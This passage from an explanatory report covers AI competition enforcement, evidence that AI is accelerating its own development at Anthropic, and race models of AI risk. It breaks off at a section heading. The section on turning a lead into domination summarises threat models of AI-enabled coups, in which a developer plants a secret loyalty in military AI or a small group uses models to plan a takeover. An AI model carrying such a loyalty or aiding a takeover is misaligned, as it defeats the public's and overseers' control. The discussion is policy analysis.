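Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend its ban on rival AI assistants in the app while the investigation continued. The European Commission opened its own case that month, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee, which the Commission provisionally considered as bad as a ban. The Commission extended its case to Italy in April, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*.

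On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains that Meta appeared to dominate consumer messaging and to be abusing that position. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* lists only two earlier orders of this kind in recent decades, against Broadcom in 2019 and IMS Health in 2001, and a court suspended the IMS Health order.

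Meta called the decision overreach. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that ordinary European businesses pay for. Meta also argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that their assistants strained its systems. The Commission rejected both points, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

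Meta's argument that AI companies don't need WhatsApp to reach users is persuasive for ChatGPT, which reached hundreds of millions of people through its own app and website. It is much weaker for an unknown newcomer. The Commission's case also rests partly on WhatsApp having previously been open to these companies. Closing a route that rivals already depend on looks more like exclusion than never opening one.

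The order does not settle whether Meta broke the law. It lasts until the European Commission finishes its investigation or June 2029, whichever comes first. Teresa Ribera, who heads EU competition policy, told reporters that the Commission hoped to decide sooner. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May.

### Few findings on chips and partnerships

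The cases on chips have produced much less. French investigators raided a company in the graphics card sector in September 2023, and the US Justice Department took responsibility for examining Nvidia in 2024. Neither has led to a publicly announced finding of a violation. In September 2025, China's market regulator reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law. That case concerns the conditions China attached to Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, and the regulator announced the finding during trade talks with the United States. The case provides little evidence about whether Nvidia shuts out other makers of AI chips.

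In the United States, the FTC has not announced any case resulting from its partnership study, though it has been investigating Microsoft's cloud and AI business separately. The CMA reviewed five deals under merger law and blocked none.

| Deal | CMA decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake in Mistral | May 2024 | The stake gave Microsoft too little influence to count as a merger |
| Microsoft's hiring from Inflection | September 2024 | It counted as a merger but did not threaten competition |
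| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Sales and market share in the UK were too small for a review |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had influence but had not gained control |

The CMA ruled on harm only in the Inflection case. In the other four, it decided that merger law did not apply, so those decisions are not evidence that the partnerships are harmless. The Inflection decision also established that hiring a team can count as a merger in Britain, which may matter more when the team comes from a stronger start-up.

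Authorities have made firmer findings on related matters. In March 2024 the French authority fined Google €250 million for breaking promises to news publishers, partly because Google had used their articles to train its chatbot without telling them. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry concluded that competition in British cloud services was not working well, citing the cost of moving data and Microsoft's software licences. The European Commission is examining whether large cloud services need stricter rules. The French and British findings concern publishers and cloud customers in general, and neither shows that a company has kept a frontier developer out of the market.

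### Too early or too slow

One explanation for so many inquiries and so few findings is that the authorities started worrying too soon. The FTC studied contracts that would keep OpenAI and Anthropic tied to their investors, and within a year both had signed large deals with other cloud companies. New developers kept appearing, and Google's chips became a serious alternative to Nvidia's. Strict rules in 2023 might have blocked investments that helped Anthropic compete with OpenAI and Google.

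Scrutiny may have contributed to this outcome, however. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while US and European authorities were examining the partnership. If a company changes a contract to avoid a case, there is no official finding to show that scrutiny had an effect.

The other explanation is that enforcement is too slow. The US government sued Google over search in October 2020 and won a remedy almost five years later, by which time ChatGPT had launched and gained hundreds of millions of users. Even the Commission's emergency order against Meta came nearly eight months after Meta changed the terms. A complainant quoted in Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures* said faster cases elsewhere had highlighted the Commission's delays. If a market can tip within a year or two, a correct decision after five years may come too late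 to restore competition.

The first explanation fits the partnerships better, because developers with successful models were able to renegotiate. The second fits distribution, where one company can close a route to customers overnight and a small rival may not survive until the final ruling. For chips, there is too little public evidence to choose between them. An authority would need to know who asked for chips during the shortage, who got them and why. That information is in the files of Nvidia and its largest customers.

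## Measurements and forecasts of AI speeding up its own development

Of the advantages economists have identified in AI, only the intelligence feedback loop might turn a market lead into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to dominate the world. Others, such as control over chips or a phone's default assistant, give a company power over customers and rivals, but not military power. Since 2026 there has been some direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development in at least one company, although most of it is secret.

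### How the loop works

A researcher at an AI lab thinks of a change to the training method, codes it, tests it on a small model and studies the results. The lab then builds the best changes into its next large model. If the lab's current model can do part of this work, the next one arrives sooner and can do more of it.

Korinek and Vipra add the condition that further progress must not become harder too fast. Suppose AI does all the research at a lab. Each time the model's capability doubles, the lab does twice as much research per month, but the next doubling takes k times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × k/2 months.

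| Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last (k) | Months taken by the first five doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5, 60.8 |

Progress speeds up if k is below 2 and slows down if it is above 2. With k at 1.5, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within four years, so it must stop holding at some point. Labs also still need people, whose number doesn't double with each new model. Research capacity therefore grows by less than a factor of two, and k has to be further below 2 for progress to speed up.

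### How a three-month lead grows or shrinks

AI that speeds up its own development can accelerate a whole industry without widening the leader's lead. Suppose two labs each double their models' capability every year, and one is three months ahead. If the leader starts doubling twice a year, how its lead changes depends on when, or whether, the follower speeds up too.

| When the follower speeds up | Leader's advantage after a year | Time the follower needs to make it up |
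|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.25 doublings | 15 months |
| When it reaches the level at which the leader sped up | 0.5 doublings | 3 months |
| On the same day as the leader | 0.25 doublings | 1.5 months |

If only the leader speeds up, its three-month lead grows fivefold in a year. If both labs speed up in the same way, each when it reaches the same level of capability, the lead stays at three months. If the follower can speed up immediately, perhaps by renting the leader's model, the lead halves.

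A lead that stays constant in months can still become more dangerous. In the lab with k at 1.5, a three-month lead initially equals a quarter of a doubling. After five doublings, the next one takes less than three months, so the same lead equals more than a whole doubling. A short lead could therefore matter a great deal if progress became extremely fast. At anything like today's pace, the main question is whether only the leader speeds up.

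### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed employees about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

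Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

The public part of the case rests on an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range is too narrow because it covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed fairly slowly before late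 2025, which could make the later pace look more impressive.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If both central estimates are right, AI added about 0.7 years of progress, measured at Anthropic's old pace, to a year that would otherwise have produced about 1.2. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

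Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of how fast training methods are improving and most of what METR learned about bottlenecks. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but the removals leave outsiders relying heavily on METR's judgment. METR publicly concluded that it found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

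METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers reported signs that this might change soon. So far, AI speeds up its own development mainly through the people who use it, and Yudkowsky's self-improving machine remains a forecast.

### Productive researchers and faster progress

Anthropic employees said in informal polls on its internal messaging system that the company's best model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Polls like these are poor evidence. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because of the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed.

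Controlled trials have become harder to run as the tools have improved. METR (2026) found that its newer trial was missing the tasks that developers expected AI to help with most, so its estimate of the benefit was probably too low.

Counting code can also overstate gains in research speed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase and that each engineer was producing about eight times as much code as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has examined what such a rise implies about research speed. If each project takes equal amounts of coding and other work, and neither can replace the other, then a researcher whose coding took no time at all could finish only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise suggests that people are writing code they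 wouldn't have bothered with before, such as tests of less promising ideas. The extra code is useful, but less valuable than an eightfold increase in research would be.

Even so, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two if AI really doubled Anthropic's progress. Cotra (2026) works through the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra also works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through both more compute and better methods. If each used to supply half of all progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total:

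0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

Better methods require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute. With no extra compute, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because a lab that improves faster also uses up its easy ideas faster.

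The result is close to the 12 from Anthropic's polls, but the agreement only weakly supports either number because the square root is an assumption. If experiments matter more than Cotra supposes, researchers would need a larger speed-up to produce the same progress, and beyond some point no amount of labour would be enough.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. The company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, judged against the pace before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup, and further acceleration must seem likely.

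On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this decision on its general pace of progress and the abilities it expected later models to have, not on results from the models it already had. A day earlier, the company had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying the model probably hadn't met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the safety document concerns only that model, while the filing concerns the company's overall direction.

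Anthropic's earlier public estimate, in its August risk report, was that AI was accelerating progress by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two, and METR calculated from that version's data that one indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company had plausibly crossed its threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

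Allowing for expectations is sensible, because a policy based only on test results will always take effect after the research behind those results has happened. But the announcement doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, so it adds little evidence that outsiders can check. Anthropic was also selling shares at the time, which gave it a reason to sound confident about its technology, although admitting that it had crossed a safety threshold could equally have put investors off.

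### Whether rivals are speeding up too

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether the company is pulling away from its competitors. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the acceleration was 1.4, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic alone. If Anthropic and the rest of the industry had been moving at the same speed before, these figures would imply that each year Anthropic gained on the others by about six months of progress at the old pace. But METR also suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. Either would make the comparison misleading.

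The speed-up also seems fairly widespread. Epoch AI found that progress across the industry had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. In that case, a new method sped up the whole industry before the company that introduced it could get far ahead.

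Labs also sell access to the models that can speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research abilities of public models are growing rapidly and have become harder to measure. A lab that falls behind in building such models may still be able to rent one from a competitor. Anthropic evidently expects other companies to get AI to speed up its own development too. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this loop the core of its business plan and warning that the company will lose to rivals if it fails.

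A better test would be to repeat METR's measurement at OpenAI and Google with the same tasks, including unreleased models. If all three companies have doubled their pace, the danger is rapid progress across the industry, but if only one has, its lead is growing by about a year every year.

### Whether scarce compute blocks the loop

AI can multiply the labour available for research much faster than a company can build data centres. A lab might have the equivalent of a million researchers but too little computing power to run their experiments without delay. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how serious this problem is, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

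They estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between research compute and labour, which measures how easily a lab can replace one with the other. More labour can make up for a shortage of compute if the elasticity is above 1, but extra labour eventually achieves almost nothing if it is below 1. Economists can infer the elasticity from how firms respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a firm that can easily substitute will buy much more compute per researcher.

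Whitfill and Wu calculated in two ways whether labour can substitute for compute in AI research, and got opposite answers. The first version used the raw amount of compute. Labs had bought far more compute for each researcher as it became far cheaper, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes. The second version adjusted for the growing size of frontier models, on the theory that an experiment is useful only if it is reasonably large compared with the models it is meant to improve. It found that compute and labour were complements, so a shortage of compute would hold research back.

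The choice of unit can reverse the result. Suppose compute per researcher rises 100-fold while a frontier-sized experiment comes to need 1,000 times as much compute. Each researcher then has 100 times as much compute but can run only a tenth as many frontier-sized experiments. Resolving the disagreement therefore requires knowing whether labs can learn what they need from small experiments, which depends on how AI research works and can't be determined from price data.

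Records from four companies over a decade are also a weak basis for a forecast. None of those companies had AI that could do much research, so the estimates describe conditions that the loop would change. AI systems doing research might learn more from each experiment by choosing experiments better, or they might run out of worthwhile things to try on small models.

METR's finding at Anthropic is some evidence against a severe compute bottleneck, since progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. But doubling the pace is a limited test, because labour may have been the tighter constraint until now, and compute could become the tighter one after another increase. If it does, the company with the most chips gains an advantage over the company with the best AI researchers, which may be a different company.

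### Forecasts of what happens next

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, published several forecasts of such an acceleration in 2025. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether better software could sustain the loop without more chips. Their key number, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort on it doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1. This is another form of Korinek and Vipra's condition, and a k of 1.5 corresponds to an r of about 1.7. Eth and Davidson thought a value above 1 was quite plausible, though the data were poor.

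In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated the size of the explosion. They thought there was about a 60 percent chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. If one lab made three years' progress in a year and its rival made only one year's, a three-month lead would grow to 27 months.

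These probabilities are informed guesses about several uncertain quantities, including r and how far software can improve before it hits a limit. They also apply only once AI can carry out the whole research process. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude could already match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but was much worse at choosing goals. The starting condition hasn't been met, so progress at Anthropic in 2026 doesn't test Forethought's main forecast.

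Some shorter-term forecasts have already proved too low. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In an earlier forecast, Redwood Research expected research engineering to go about twice as fast by early 2027. If Cotra's estimate of the labour speed-up is roughly right, Anthropic had passed that level by October 2026.

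Cotra calculates that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but a weak basis for predicting a date. The public data show about a year of faster progress, which fits a one-time shift to a faster, steady pace as well as it fits the start of continuing acceleration. These two patterns imply very different forecasts. Forecasters who underestimated progress in 2026 could easily overcorrect.

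### How leads close

If only one lab speeds up, it has to keep its advantage from spreading to rivals. Most labs published their research on model design fairly freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Korinek and Vipra note that competition ended this practice. But publication still helps methods spread, because open-weight developers such as DeepSeek describe many of theirs.

People also carry knowledge between developers when they change jobs. A researcher may know which expensive experiments failed, which saves the new employer from repeating them. New developers often have to hire from the market leaders and pay a premium to do so, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

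Spies and hackers may steal knowledge that competitors can't get by hiring. In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and stole details of the company's technology. Stealing a trained model would be far more serious, since the thief could use it for research immediately. Rivals can also imitate a model through distillation, as long as its owner lets customers use it.

Shared suppliers also narrow the gap between labs. Anthropic and OpenAI both buy computing from Microsoft and Amazon, whose engineers learn what each customer needs and can build it for others. A chip that makes one lab's experiments cheaper usually does the same for its competitors within a few months.

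Anthropic's redactions are indirect evidence that these forces still work. If only the company's own models could produce the acceleration, competitors would gain little from reading how it happened.

However, most of these channels move at human speed. If a competitor takes six months to learn of a new method and adopt it, the delay leaves it half a doubling behind when capability doubles yearly, and two doublings behind when capability doubles every three months. Automation could also leave fewer people who understand the methods well enough to take them elsewhere. But it might speed up copying too, since a follower's AI could reconstruct a method from a few hints. Whether Patel's expectation that advances spread quickly still holds once research is automated will depend on which effect is stronger.

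### Models that no customer has used

Market data can miss a growing technical lead because customers see only the models that a developer releases. Suppose the leader uses each new model internally for six months before selling it, while the follower waits only one month. If the follower's released models match the leader's three months later, the market data show a three-month lead, but the actual lead is eight months. If the follower holds its models back longer than the leader does, market data overstate the leader's advantage.

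This problem has already affected measurements of acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Including the internal models makes a lasting change of pace look much more likely. METR had the internal models' test scores and the dates on which most employees could start using them, but neither asked for nor received access to the models.

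Withholding a model costs the developer sales, which limits how long it can afford to wait. The cost is smaller if its second-best model is good enough to keep customers, or if it earns more by using its chips for research than for answering the public's questions. Under those conditions, a falling market share could mean that a lab is putting its best resources into speeding up its own AI development. Such a lab would look weaker on prices, token sales and web visits.

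Even the developer may notice an acceleration late. Anthropic disclosed to investors that it had in the past failed to identify a significant one until after it had happened. A competition authority working from annual sales figures would find out much later than the developer.

### From a technical lead to domination

A lab that got 15 months ahead would still own little more than a very capable program, running largely on other companies' machines. Its suppliers could cut off its access to those machines, or a government could order them to. To dominate others, the lab would have to turn its technical lead into wealth, military force or control of a state before they reacted.

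Wealth is the most natural route to dominance for a company, and revenue also buys the compute that helps AI speed up its own development. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in 2026 implies $68 billion a year. Tenfold annual growth from there would bring it to $68 trillion in three years, about two thirds of the $100 trillion world economy that Korinek and Vipra cite. The calculation mostly shows how much would have to go right for Anthropic to become that large, and its growth had already slowed well below tenfold a year by the third quarter.

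Davidson's *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) considers a leader that wins through economic growth alone. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one never increases its share. But if AI and robots build more AI and robots, growth may speed up, and a leader that stays the same length of time ahead then gains a growing share of output. An economy that is one year ahead is 7 percent larger when output doubles every ten years, twice as large when it doubles every year, and 4,096 times as large when it doubles every month.

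The last of these cases requires factories, mines and power stations that can also double every month. Software alone can't supply them, and the leader may need materials or machines from the countries it is outgrowing. A country is a much better candidate than a company, because it controls its own territory and can defend its property.

A company might instead gain power through the government it serves. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that replaces those people removes this check. A leader could demand systems that obey one person, a developer could build a secret loyalty into systems it sells to the army, or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan a takeover.

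This supplies a step missing from Korinek and Vipra's warning that market concentration could become political power. A company supplying AI to the armed forces would have a far better chance of planting a hidden loyalty in it as the sole supplier than as one of several, because a rival supplier's models could help inspect its work. Market share alone wouldn't be enough, since the government would also have to hand over important decisions or weapons to systems it couldn't check.

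A government could also take over the leading lab. It would already have an army, police and the power to tax, so it would need fewer further steps than the company to become the single winner. Other countries' nuclear weapons would still be an obstacle.

All of these routes depend on someone controlling the AI, and that control may not last. Anthropic warned investors that as Claude takes over more of its development work, parts of the process may become hard for any person or group to understand and control.

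## Proposed remedies and their conflict with safety

Most proposals for keeping AI competitive would help rivals catch up with the leader. If the leader's model is dangerous, more developers would then have dangerous models, and a closer race may tempt every developer to take more risks. Korinek and Vipra warn that attempts to increase competition "may squarely collide with efforts to regulate AI safety". The severity of this conflict depends on the remedy.

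### Matching each remedy to an advantage

Korinek and Vipra go through the leader's possible advantages and look for a policy that would weaken each one.

| What protects the leader | Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data from its users | Sharing data with rivals | Privacy law limits transfers |
| The cost of switching | Common interfaces, subscriptions that cover several models | Little help if one model is much better |
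| Control of chips, cloud or distribution | Merger review, rules on access | Motives are hard to prove |
| Better models for its own research | Disclosing research, giving outsiders the best tools | Dangerous capabilities spread too |
| Customers who can't do without it | Non-discrimination rules | Someone has to judge what equal treatment is |

Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limit data sharing by restricting the transfer of personal data, and so can favour whichever company already has the most. Regulators could instead stop a large company from using one service's data to train models for another. Or companies could use *federated learning*, in which they train a shared model together while each keeps its own data. These issues will matter little at the frontier if Goldstein and Salib are right that user data have become nearly irrelevant there.

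Common interfaces are a more modest remedy. A business's software sends requests to a model in a format that the model's developer chooses. If all developers used the same format, businesses could change supplier almost as easily as people change phone networks while keeping their number. Flat monthly fees also discourage people from trying a second chatbot, so Korinek and Vipra suggest services that offer several chatbots for one fee. These measures conflict little with safety because they don't give anyone a more capable model.

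Merger review works best before a deal closes, since a company can't unlearn a rival's secrets if a court later undoes the purchase. Foreclosure without a merger is harder to stop, at least in the United States. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* describes a three-part test for illegal refusals to deal, taken from a case against Facebook. The monopolist must have dealt with the rival before, must still sell the product to similar customers, and must be giving up short-term profit to harm competition. Some courts also require that the refusal have no conceivable legitimate reason. A cloud company that cut off an AI start-up could probably win by saying that it needed the chips for its own model, even if they barely improved it. Slawson wants new laws that require suppliers of computing power to treat customers neutrally.

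For the intelligence feedback loop, Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring developers to share research results and giving outsiders quick access to the leader's best tools. This is the only remedy in the table that directly addresses how a market lead could become a decisive strategic advantage. It also conflicts most with safety, because a model that speeds up a rival's research may also speed up a criminal's work.

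Non-discrimination rules are meant for a supplier that has become as essential as an electricity company. American utility law requires utilities to charge similar customers the same price for similar service. An AI developer under such a rule couldn't favour its own apps over those of businesses that rent its model. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes comparable duties on very large platforms. But a company must first meet the size criteria for three years, as Korinek and Vipra note, and the leading AI model can change several times in that period.

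Even a well-designed remedy can fail to help consumers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) analyzes a market in which two companies adapt a developer's AI model and sell the result, as makers of legal assistants do. If a policy forces their prices down, they earn less from each improvement and may spend less on improving the product. In this analysis, such policies help consumers only when computing or preparing data is expensive, while subsidies for computing help only when both are cheap. Policies that make quality easier to compare always help consumers. A regulator would therefore need to know the industry's costs, which are falling, before choosing between a subsidy and a price policy.

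### Separate, regulate or wait

Korinek and Vipra mostly offer options for authorities to consider. Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act now, using the law developed for railways, telephones and power companies.

The strongest proposed remedy is *structural separation*, which keeps a company out of certain lines of business. In 1906 the Hepburn Act barred American railroads from carrying most goods that they had a stake in, so that they couldn't favour their own cargo. A similar rule for AI would stop cloud companies from also selling models and apps. Regulators could enforce it fairly easily because they would only have to check which businesses a company was in, whereas a non-discrimination rule requires them to examine individual prices and decisions. But separation would force Google to choose between its cloud business and Gemini.

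Narechania and Sitaraman would require companies that stay integrated to offer equal access at published prices. An access rule needs a price rule because a supplier could otherwise admit a rival but charge it a ruinous fee. They also propose a *public option*, a government-run cloud that would compete with private ones and serve researchers whose needs the market doesn't meet.

Some advocates of early regulation reject the argument that AI is changing too fast to regulate. They say the technology changes quickly but the industry's structure is fairly stable. If regulators wait until they understand a technology, the companies behind it may have become too powerful to regulate, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Ordinary antitrust cases also proceed one company at a time and begin only after the conduct they challenge has started.

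This reasoning fits chips and cloud computing much better than models. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* proposed the same programme again but described the market for models as more competitive than the layers beneath it.

Goldstein and Salib argue that the best remedy, even for a natural monopoly in AI, might be "nothing, at least for now". Utility regulation accepts a single supplier and has officials set its price and quality, which would be disastrous in a field where nobody knows what next year's best method will be. They add that utility regulation conflicts with funding new competitors, so a government can't sensibly adopt every proposed remedy.

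They doubt that a public option would achieve much, because private money is plentiful and a government laboratory would have to compete for researchers with companies reportedly offering pay packages of $100 million. They would still support a state project with a goal that the market neglects. Their objection is weaker against a public cloud, which could serve universities without building a frontier model or hiring researchers who can build one.

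The two programmes overlap less than they seem to, because Goldstein and Salib deliberately confine their analysis to general-purpose models and say that chips and cloud computing look considerably more concentrated. A government could follow their advice on models and still separate cloud companies from their AI businesses.

### Profit as a spur to innovation

Goldstein and Salib base their advice partly on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. A company invests in research because it hopes to earn more than its rivals for a while, and patents rely on the same incentive.

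More competition can strengthen or weaken the incentive to innovate. Suppose two equally advanced companies compete hard and earn $2 billion a year each, and a better model would raise the winner's profit to $10 billion. So innovating is worth $8 billion a year to the winner. If they competed gently and earned $6 billion each, it would be worth only $4 billion, so tough competition makes them innovate more. Tough competition has the opposite effect on a company that has fallen behind and earns nothing, because catching up is worth $2 billion if competition is tough and $6 billion if it is gentle.

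Innovation can therefore peak at a moderate level of competition. Goldstein and Salib attribute this "sweet spot" to Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model, but in that model research rises with monopoly profit. The peak comes from a 2005 paper that Aghion and Howitt wrote with Nicholas Bloom, Richard Blundell and Rachel Griffith.

Goldstein and Salib think AI may be close to the peak, with about four companies at the frontier and cheap followers soon eroding their profits. That is plausible, but the theory doesn't identify where the peak is, and rapid progress under today's conditions doesn't prove that progress would be slower under others. The 1992 model also allows for too much research, for the same reason that free entry can bring in too many firms, and the problem is worse if the research is dangerous.

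### What a monopoly would do to prices and wages

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, explain what could go wrong if governments waited too long. They model a country that imports AI from a supplier that may have market power. The supplier can charge a usage fee, which rises with each use, and an access fee, which a business pays once regardless of how much it uses. Usage fees raise the cost of everything businesses make with AI. Access fees keep some businesses from opening, which leaves customers with less choice.

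Suppose a business pays someone $40,000 a year for work that an AI system can do with $5,000 of computing. If competing suppliers charge $5,000, the business automates the job and can cut its own prices. If a monopolist charges $39,000, the business will still automate. The worker loses the job either way, but in the second case customers get almost none of the savings. The monopolist has to charge less than people would accept to do the work, so if many displaced workers compete for jobs and the wage falls to $30,000, it has to charge less than that.

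Athey and Scott Morton call the result a "double harm" because a higher price leaves the jobs automated and makes goods more expensive for people whose wages have already fallen. In many models of automation, by contrast, a higher price for a machine protects workers because businesses use less of it. The country can also end up poorer overall, since the fees go abroad.

If a government capped one of an established monopoly's two fees, the supplier would raise the other, so Athey and Scott Morton recommend regulating both. They also recommend helping displaced workers into other jobs and adopting policies that make monopoly less likely. The difficulty of setting two fair prices for a product that changes every few months is a good reason to enforce competition law early, before a monopoly is established.

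The result depends on AI completely replacing the worker over a range of prices. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) conclude that a developer concerned with job stability as well as profit should at first charge more than the profit-maximising price, especially if its AI threatens low-paid workers. This makes sense if the higher price slows automation, but if businesses automate anyway, it only moves money from their customers to the developer. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Neither paper describes current prices, which have been falling.

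### Why more teams can mean more danger

These economic arguments leave out the risk of an AI disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus s, so more caution slows a team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

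If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much a team minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and stresses that a disaster leaves every team with 0.

Suppose all the teams know one another's skill, and the best is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It will stay back only if

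s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.2 and accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster.

Adding teams makes a close race more likely. If each team's skill is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best two teams is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. The model uses this distribution of skill to calculate the average chance of disaster.

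| Enmity, e | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 45% |

The race is bad for the teams too. With five teams and enmity of 0.5, each expects a payoff of about 0.2, but each would expect 0.6 if all of them chose complete safety. They would all gain from an agreement they could enforce.

Knowing more about rivals can also raise the danger. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and neither knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose complete safety. Once skills are public, the average risk is 42 percent. A rule that made developers announce how capable their secret models are could therefore increase the risk, although it would also help governments prepare.

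In this model, a new team matters only if it might come first or second. A company that is a year behind with no chance of winning doesn't change the leader's choice. Policies that help low-cost followers are therefore much less worrying than policies that help the second-best developer catch up with the best.

### The assumptions behind the race

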